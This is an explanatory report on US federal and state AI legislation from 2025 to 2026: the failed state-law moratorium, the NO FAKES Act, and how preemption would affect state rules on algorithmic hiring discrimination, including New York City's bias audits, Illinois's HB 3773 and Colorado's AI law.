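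The compromise lasted about a day. On Monday 30 June, Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, Cantwell's office gathered objections from more than twenty groups. Many were unions and consumer advocates that had opposed every version. Others raised concerns closer to Blackburn's. Songwriters of North America said its members would lack adequate recourse when AI exploited their work or likeness. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis complained of a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would end legal protections for children and content creators.

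Blackburn abandoned the deal that night. In a statement to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, she called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and said it could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She was open to preempting state laws, but only once Congress had passed federal replacements such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law.

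On the Senate floor, Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement." Cruz blamed "outside interests" for sinking it, naming China, California's governor Gavin Newsom and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, among others, but not Bannon or the Republican governors. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how anyone voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call. She had offered the amendment with Cantwell, Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins, and its full text was "Strike section 40012." The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 at around 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

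The 99–1 vote is poor evidence of what the moratorium would have done to state laws, although Cantwell described the result as the Senate saying "that we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". Cruz, who had insisted for weeks that general laws were safe, also voted to remove the moratorium. The compromise was no longer before the Senate, so nobody voted on its burden clause. Senators also had reasons unrelated to the ban's scope, and Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to the risk to their states' broadband grants. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators had little to gain from defending the moratorium that remained. A senator could therefore have thought the ELVIS Act was safe and still voted with Blackburn.

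### Likeness rights in later federal proposals

Blackburn spent the next year trying to write preemption she had said she could accept. On 18 March 2026 she released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would turn Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws into statute, according to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that the draft would override at least some state AI laws while leaving states some consumer-protection powers. When Blackburn first announced the plan in December, she said it would include the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital replicas of real people.

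The NO FAKES Act would do nationally much of what the ELVIS Act does in Tennessee. It would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Online platforms would have to remove AI deepfakes not licensed by the person portrayed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Blackburn and her colleagues introduced a revised version in May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. Its sponsors include Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium.

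Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating to support the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and age-verification rules in exchange for federal preemption of some state AI laws. Blackburn led the talks for Congress. Her spokesperson said that the package would preempt state laws only on the subjects it covered. Likeness would have been one of those subjects, so Tennessee might have lost some control over its own law. But Tennesseans would have had a federal right to rely on, which the 2025 moratorium did not offer. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, objected that the trade would give up "free expression online for free markets".

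The trade failed, partly because of Cruz. Over the summer he told Trump that the package could not realistically pass the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He had voted for the NO FAKES Act in committee, but when Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent on 30 September, he objected that it might cover satire and the AI-generated videos that Trump posts.

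As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is law. The NO FAKES Act has cleared committee but not the full Senate. Blackburn's broader bill got no further than a draft, which the law firm Manatt thought unlikely to advance in its original form (*Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*). The White House and Congress have announced no deal on the trade. Bills that have not passed will expire when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 Senate seats according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The NO FAKES Act has Democratic sponsors who could reintroduce it. Preemption looks harder to revive, since House Democrats responded to Blackburn's draft in March with a bill to protect the states' power to regulate AI.

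## Laws on algorithmic discrimination and general civil-rights law

In statements that Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee collected on 30 June 2025, the ACLU warned that the moratorium would undermine existing state protections against AI that leads to discriminatory outcomes in housing, credit, education and employment. The National Women's Law Center Action Fund thought the compromise text still threatened those protections. But the R Street Institute, which supported the measure, counted civil-rights law among the generally applicable laws that the moratorium exempted.

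The two sides were mostly talking about different laws. Nearly every state has a general statute against discrimination in hiring, usually written long before employers used AI. A few states and cities have added rules that apply only to automated systems, and Illinois has put such rules in its general statute.

### One applicant, three kinds of law

Suppose a woman who left work for five years to raise children applies for an office job. The employer's software scores every application and rejects the lower-scoring half, including hers, before anyone reads them. She suspects that the software marks down gaps in employment, which are more common among women. Nobody set out to reject women, so her best claim is "disparate impact", which means that the employer used a neutral-looking practice that screened out more women than men and can't show that the job required the practice.

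A general civil-rights statute applies to employers' decisions however they make them. An applicant rejected by software that screens out every résumé with a gap could bring the same claim if a clerk had done the screening. A court would therefore probably have held that the statute does not regulate AI, and her lawsuit could then have proceeded under every version of the moratorium.

If a judge had decided that applying the statute to screening software regulated AI, she would have needed the exception for general laws, which offered her less protection than R Street implied. On the stricter reading of the House text and the Senate draft of 5 June, that exception protected only laws meant to promote AI. The compromise text was easier to satisfy on that point, but it added the burden clause and did not include civil-rights laws among its examples of general laws.

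An employer could have argued that disparate-impact claims burden AI disproportionately, because software applies one rule to thousands of people and records every result, which makes a disparity easy to prove. That argument looks weak, because the same statute covers written tests and height requirements, and good evidence against a defendant is not normally a legal burden. Still, the plaintiff would have had to litigate the point before the court considered whether the software discriminated.

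New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants beforehand that it will use the tool.

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, was broader. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Employers using these systems also had to have a risk-management program, carry out impact assessments and notify the people affected (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

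Neither law would likely have survived the moratorium. The House text's definition of an automated decision system nearly matches New York City's definition of a hiring tool, and both use the phrase "simplified output", so the city could hardly have argued that its law covered something else. Neither law carries criminal penalties, and no general law requires bias audits of human recruiters. The burden clause would not have mattered, because it applied only to generally applicable laws.

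HB 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, added AI provisions to a general civil-rights statute, the Illinois Human Rights Act. It bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group, or from using ZIP codes as a proxy for one. Employers must also give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing.

Illinois would have argued that the "law" in question was the whole Human Rights Act, which is about as general as a statute can be. But that reading would have let any state escape the moratorium by inserting its AI rules into an old code, the kind of evasion R Street predicted. A court would more likely have gone clause by clause:

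- The ban on discriminatory effects singles out AI. But if the act's general ban already covers practices with such effects, as federal law does, the AI clause mostly repeats it and the applicant loses little.
- The ban on using ZIP codes as a proxy could have survived, since an employer can break it with a map and a pencil. Its place under a heading about AI counts against it.
- The notice duty applies only to AI and would have failed.

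The results for the applicant, assuming that her state took the federal money where that was a condition, look like this:

| Her claim or protection | House text | Senate text | Compromise text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit under the general ban on discrimination | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives, perhaps after a dispute over the burden clause |
| Illinois's ban on AI with discriminatory effects | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
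| Notice that AI is in use | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| New York City's bias audit | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Colorado's duty of care and impact assessments | Lost | Lost | Lost |

R Street was right about the old right to sue, and the ACLU was right about most of the newer rules. But the ACLU's phrase "existing state protections" was a stretch, because only New York City's law, of these three AI laws, was in force when the Senate voted. The National Women's Law Center Action Fund also exaggerated in writing that there were "no federal protections in place". Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hiring software like any other hiring practice, and a moratorium on state laws would not have affected it. But Trump had ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, so applicants had more reason to rely on state law.

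### Why audits and notices matter in a lawsuit

The applicant can prove almost none of her case from her own rejection. To win, she has to identify the practice that excluded her and show that it excluded women at a higher rate. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the job, and she can answer that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked.

A New York City audit compares how often software selects applicants from different groups. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the software passes 600 of the men and 400 of the women, the selection rates are 60% and 40%, and the "impact ratio" is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The city's audits must report these ratios by sex and by race and ethnicity, and anyone can read the summary without suing.

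Without an audit, a rejected applicant would normally have to sue before she could demand the employer's data, and a judge can dismiss the suit at the outset if she can't allege facts that make discrimination plausible. Without a notice, she might not even know that software had rejected her. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday under federal law, had to infer it. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform, and one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2024 a federal judge in California let his disparate-impact claims proceed, and in May 2025 the judge allowed the age claims to go forward on behalf of other applicants too. His case shows that general law can reach AI hiring tools, but few applicants would have as much evidence as he did.

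The AI-specific laws also had gaps. New York City doesn't ban a tool that scores badly, and its rules cover only tools whose output outweighs every other factor or overrides a human decision, so an employer has room to decide that its tool is exempt. Only Colorado's attorney general could enforce SB 24-205, so the applicant could not have sued under it. She would have seen the impact assessment only if her lawyer obtained it in a separate discrimination suit. Losing these laws would have reduced the evidence available to her more than the claims she could bring.

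### What happened to Colorado's law

Colorado's law never took effect, even though Congress dropped the moratorium. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024, and state lawmakers spent the next two years trying to agree on changes. In August 2025 they agreed only to delay its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company alleged that the law would force developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. Its constitutional claims included free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection.

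The federal government joined the case on 24 April. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's December 2025 executive order. The Justice Department (2026) claimed that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment in two ways:

1. **It compelled discrimination.** Companies had to prevent even unintentional disparities between groups. The department argued that they would do so by adjusting their systems according to race and sex.
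2. **It permitted discrimination.** The law exempted systems whose only purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The first argument could reach well beyond AI. An employer facing an ordinary disparate-impact suit also has a reason to look at the race and sex of the people it rejects. If a court found this pressure unconstitutional, the general civil-rights statutes that R Street called safe would be open to the same challenge. The second argument is narrower, because Colorado could have answered it by deleting one exemption. No court has ruled on either argument.

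Three days later, on 27 April, a magistrate judge approved an enforcement pause that the parties had jointly requested. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Attorney General Phil Weiser from starting an investigation or any other enforcement under SB 24-205 "or any legislation replacing or amending" it from that year's session. The pause covers every violation up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, and xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to request one. The order does not limit the pause to any company, although Cooper and colleagues describe it as protecting xAI.

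The legislature then replaced the law with SB 26-189. Sponsors introduced the bill on 1 May, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, though Polis and Weiser had wanted changes long before xAI sued.

The new law "scraps all references to algorithmic discrimination", as CFO Dive reported. It also drops the mandatory risk-management programs and annual impact assessments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*. What remains is mainly a set of rights to information and review, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarizes. From 1 January 2027, the applicant would get:

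- notice that the employer uses automated technology in its decision;
- a plain-language account of the technology's role, within 30 days of her rejection;
- a chance to correct factual errors in her personal data;
- on request, meaningful human review and reconsideration.

She could correct a wrong date in her employment history but not the score itself, because the act excludes predictions and scores from correction (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The act gives her no new right to sue. If she sues under existing discrimination law, the act sets out how a court should divide fault between the employer and the software's developer. It also voids contract terms that would make one company cover liability for another's discriminatory acts (Holland & Knight, 2026).

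Colorado's legislature removed the duty to prevent discrimination but kept the notices and human review. The House text would have blocked this milder law too, because the law's duties apply only to automated decisions.

As of early December 2026, nobody can enforce Colorado's new law. Attorney General Weiser must adopt rules by 1 January, according to his office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and the office was still taking comments on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

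The court's pause protects companies more than that offer does. If the pause holds, an employer can ignore the new duties in January 2027 and the attorney general cannot punish it, even later, for violations during the paused period. On 16 November the docket still showed no injunction motion from xAI. It is unclear how much of the case will remain, because the duty that the Justice Department attacked is gone. xAI would have to amend its complaint to challenge what is left, perhaps by arguing that the required notices compel speech.

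### What the executive order can and cannot do

Trump signed the executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025, five months after the moratorium failed. It did not suspend any state law. A president can direct federal agencies, but displacing state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law is invalid. The order therefore works indirectly:

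- **Lawsuits.** It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force still needs a legal ground that exists apart from the order, such as equal protection in the Colorado case.
- **A list of "onerous" laws.** The Commerce Department had to publish one by 11 March 2026. Cooper and colleagues found that it had not done so by 29 April.
- **Money.** The order told Commerce to withhold part of the BEAD broadband money from states on that list, specifically funds left over after network construction. This revives the method of the Senate text without a statute behind it, so a state could challenge the condition as one that Congress never approved.
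- **Agency action.** It asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider whether federal rules displace some state AI laws.
- **Legislation.** It told White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order's exemptions limit only the legislation it recommends, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law if it found a legal ground. The exemptions cover child safety, data-center infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI, and other topics can be added. Neither deepfakes nor civil rights is on the list, although a law on sexual deepfakes of children would presumably count as child safety.

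The order singled out Colorado's law, claiming that it might make AI models "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. In July 2026, two months after the law's repeal, a federal proposal against state AI laws still named the Colorado law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that recommended preempting state AI laws that impose undue burdens while leaving states free to enforce general laws, including those on fraud and consumer protection. The framework is close to the 2025 compromise text and leaves the applicant with the same problem. She could probably still sue for discrimination, but she might lose her right to know that software rejected her.

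### The Obernolte–Trahan draft and the position in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower plan on 4 June 2026. Their draft would preempt state laws for three years and write several existing federal AI programs into statute, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as covering state laws "related to AI development". The important difference is that the 2025 House text also covered laws on the use of AI.

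Laws on the *use* of AI should therefore survive. New York City's audit rule and the Illinois notice duty apply to employers who use a tool, as do most of the new rights Colorado gives applicants. But Colorado also requires developers to give employers documentation on a system's training data and known limits, and the draft could well block that duty. Without those documents, an employer would find it harder to explain to the applicant what the software did. Some cases would be unclear. For example, an employer that trains a screening tool on records of its own past hires is arguably both developer and user.

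Critics faulted the draft for being too weak as well as for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's view that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators had a tougher draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Members of both chambers had by then introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

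As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that broadly preempts state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats' midterm victory to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now but thinks it could lead to a federal standard. A standard that Democrats help write would probably impose its own duties on AI companies, as the September draft does.
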